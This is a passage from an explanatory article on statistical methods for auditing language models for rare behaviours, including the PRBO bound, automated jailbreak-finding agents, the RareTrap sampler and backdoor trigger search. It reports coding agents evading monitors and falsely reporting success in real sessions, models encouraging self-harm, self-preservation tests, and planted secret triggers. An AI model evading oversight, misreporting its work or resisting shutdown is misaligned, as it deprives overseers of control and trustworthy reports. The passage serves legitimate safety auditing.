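| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 999,900 |

With the 25 draws Li and colleagues use, the chance of finding at least one prompt that works reaches 95% only if at least 11% of the investigator's prompts work. If 1% work, the chance is 22%.

The same calculation applies to failures. If 299 independent draws produce no success, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only for the distribution the draws came from. Successive prompts from a chain aren't independent, so the token-editing chain would need almost 450,000 steps to produce 299 independent draws.

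Jones and colleagues note that developers may test a model on thousands of examples but deploy it on a much larger scale. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but would appear about ten times in a million conversations.

### Finding a single example

An auditor who wants to refute the claim that a model never writes a certain text should usually use a search, since one working prompt is enough. If the model samples its answers at random, the auditor may have to run that prompt more than once. For a prompt that works 1% of the time, the table's 299 runs give a 95% chance of producing the text at least once.

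Sampling has an advantage when the auditor has to show that the behaviour can arise in ordinary use, since a garbled prompt is not evidence of that. A search restricted to realistic prompts can also work, but it needs a way to tell which prompts make the behaviour more likely. If one prompt produces the behaviour once in 100,000 answers and another once in 1,000, a hundred answers to each will probably contain no examples, and the two prompts will look equally useless.

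Neil Chowdhury, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, proposed a solution in June 2025 in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. Their propensity bound (PRBO) takes answers from a second distribution q(y|x), which shows the behaviour more readily than the target model does. It then corrects for how unlikely the target model would be to write those answers. If s(y) is a grade between 0 and 1 for how clearly answer y shows the behaviour, then

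log(average of s(y) over the target's answers) ≥ average over answers from q of [log s(y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

This is a lower bound for the same reason as the earlier one on log p(y).

Suppose a prompt leads to harmful advice once in 100,000 answers. Ordinary sampling would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. If q writes only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model does, and each gets a grade of 1, then every such answer is 100,000 times less probable under the target model than under q. A single answer therefore gives the natural logarithm of the true rate, −11.5. A real q will fit less well. If its answers averaged −16, the lower bound on the rate would be only about one in nine million. A low bound can therefore mean either that the behaviour is rare or that q is a poor match.

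*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains that this reward can guide training before the target model has given any successful answer of its own. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used it to train agents to write realistic prompts for models in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The agents found previously unknown behaviours, including cases in which a model encouraged self-harm in reply to an ordinary-seeming prompt. Because the agents learn to raise the bound, they search for the prompts with the highest rates. Their success is good evidence that such prompts exist, but not of how often people type them.

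Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (July 2026) ran a larger audit in *WeirdChat*, looking for unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. One of their two methods had access to the model's internals and gradually changed prompts to bring out a given behaviour. The other generated and tested many prompts without that access. They published over 175,000 transcripts, grouped into more than 1,300 patterns of prompt and behaviour. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat.

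A judge model used a list of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each answer showed the behaviour. Automated search tends to find gaps in such lists. An early list for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as self-harm, so people reviewed transcripts over several rounds until the judge consistently agreed with them.

Chowdhury and colleagues then had the models answer the prompts many more times to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. These are values of p(y|x), the rate after a given kind of prompt, and do not measure how common that kind of prompt is. If a kind of prompt with a 1% rate came up in one conversation in a million, it would cause the behaviour once in 100 million conversations.

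### Estimating how often it happens

The overall frequency of a behaviour, p(y), depends on the prior over prompts. Ordinary sampling, importance sampling and SMC can estimate it, while Markov chains sample without computing it.

Data from real use is the best prior when it is available. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading a monitor in about 2% of them, and of falsely reporting success in about another 2%. If the sessions are treated as independent, the standard error of each rate is only about 0.15 percentage points. But a behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in about 2,900 sessions could easily be absent from the sample.

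*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used SMC to reach rarer events. Its method, RareTrap, estimated how often a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost endlessly. RareTrap needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

RareTrap defines its own prior. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small model, usually Qwen3-0.6B. The tokens nearest to those points form the prompt. The procedure does nothing to make adjacent tokens fit together, so the prompts are unlikely to resemble anything a user would write.

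The sampler starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It makes small changes to the random numbers used to generate them and accepts only changes that keep the answer above the new minimum length, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Then it repeats the process with a higher minimum. Each stage before the last multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, and the last stage multiplies it by the share of prompts that reach the target.

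For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the minimum answer length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. After 3,700 evaluations, the estimated probability of an answer that long was about one in 3,000. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 8,900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens for about 1.3% of prompts.

Sampling in stages saves more evaluations as events become rarer. For a probability of one in 10,000, four stages of 1,000 prompts would give a standard error of about 19% of the estimate if the prompts in each stage were independent. This would take 3,700 evaluations, while ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 for the same accuracy. The prompts aren't fully independent, because each later stage starts from only 100 prompts from the stage before, so the real advantage is smaller.

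Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against ordinary sampling in four settings. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within ordinary sampling's 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks cover.

Changing the prior changed the results far more than sampling error is likely to. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts when its own embeddings defined the prior, but for 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B's did. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A fixed prior is still useful for comparing models. With Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings, the share of prompts that produced 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models.

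Anthropic's tool Bloom also compares models this way, but with generated scenarios. For each of 16 models and four behaviours, including self-preservation, it measured the share of test runs that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Because the scenarios are designed to elicit the behaviour, these shares can be used to rank models but would probably overstate how often a typical user sees it.

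Other methods reduce the number of answers an auditor has to generate. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports a thirtyfold reduction compared with ordinary sampling for rare harmful behaviours in Qwen 3 4B. None of these methods corrects a prior over prompts that differs from what users type.

### Triggers that no user would type

A realistic prior is a disadvantage when someone has planted a secret trigger. Suppose a model always writes y after reading a certain string of random tokens, which has a prior probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and writes y with probability 10⁻¹⁵ after each ordinary prompt. The trigger's share of the posterior is then about 10⁻²⁵, so a correct sampler will almost never return it.

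Giving the likelihood more weight can reverse this. If the sampler raises the likelihood to the third power, the ordinary prompts together contribute 10⁻⁴⁵ and the trigger still contributes 10⁻⁴⁰, so the trigger outweighs them by 100,000 to one. A maximum-likelihood search ignores the prior altogether. Both changes may be unnecessary for a trigger made of ordinary words, such as a date or a company's name, because natural prompts will sometimes contain the trigger.

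Even when the objective favours the trigger, the method still has to find it. A six-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 10²⁸ possible strings. If getting five tokens right has no more effect than getting none right, finding the trigger is as hard as recovering the input behind a hash, whether the method uses a search or a sampling chain.
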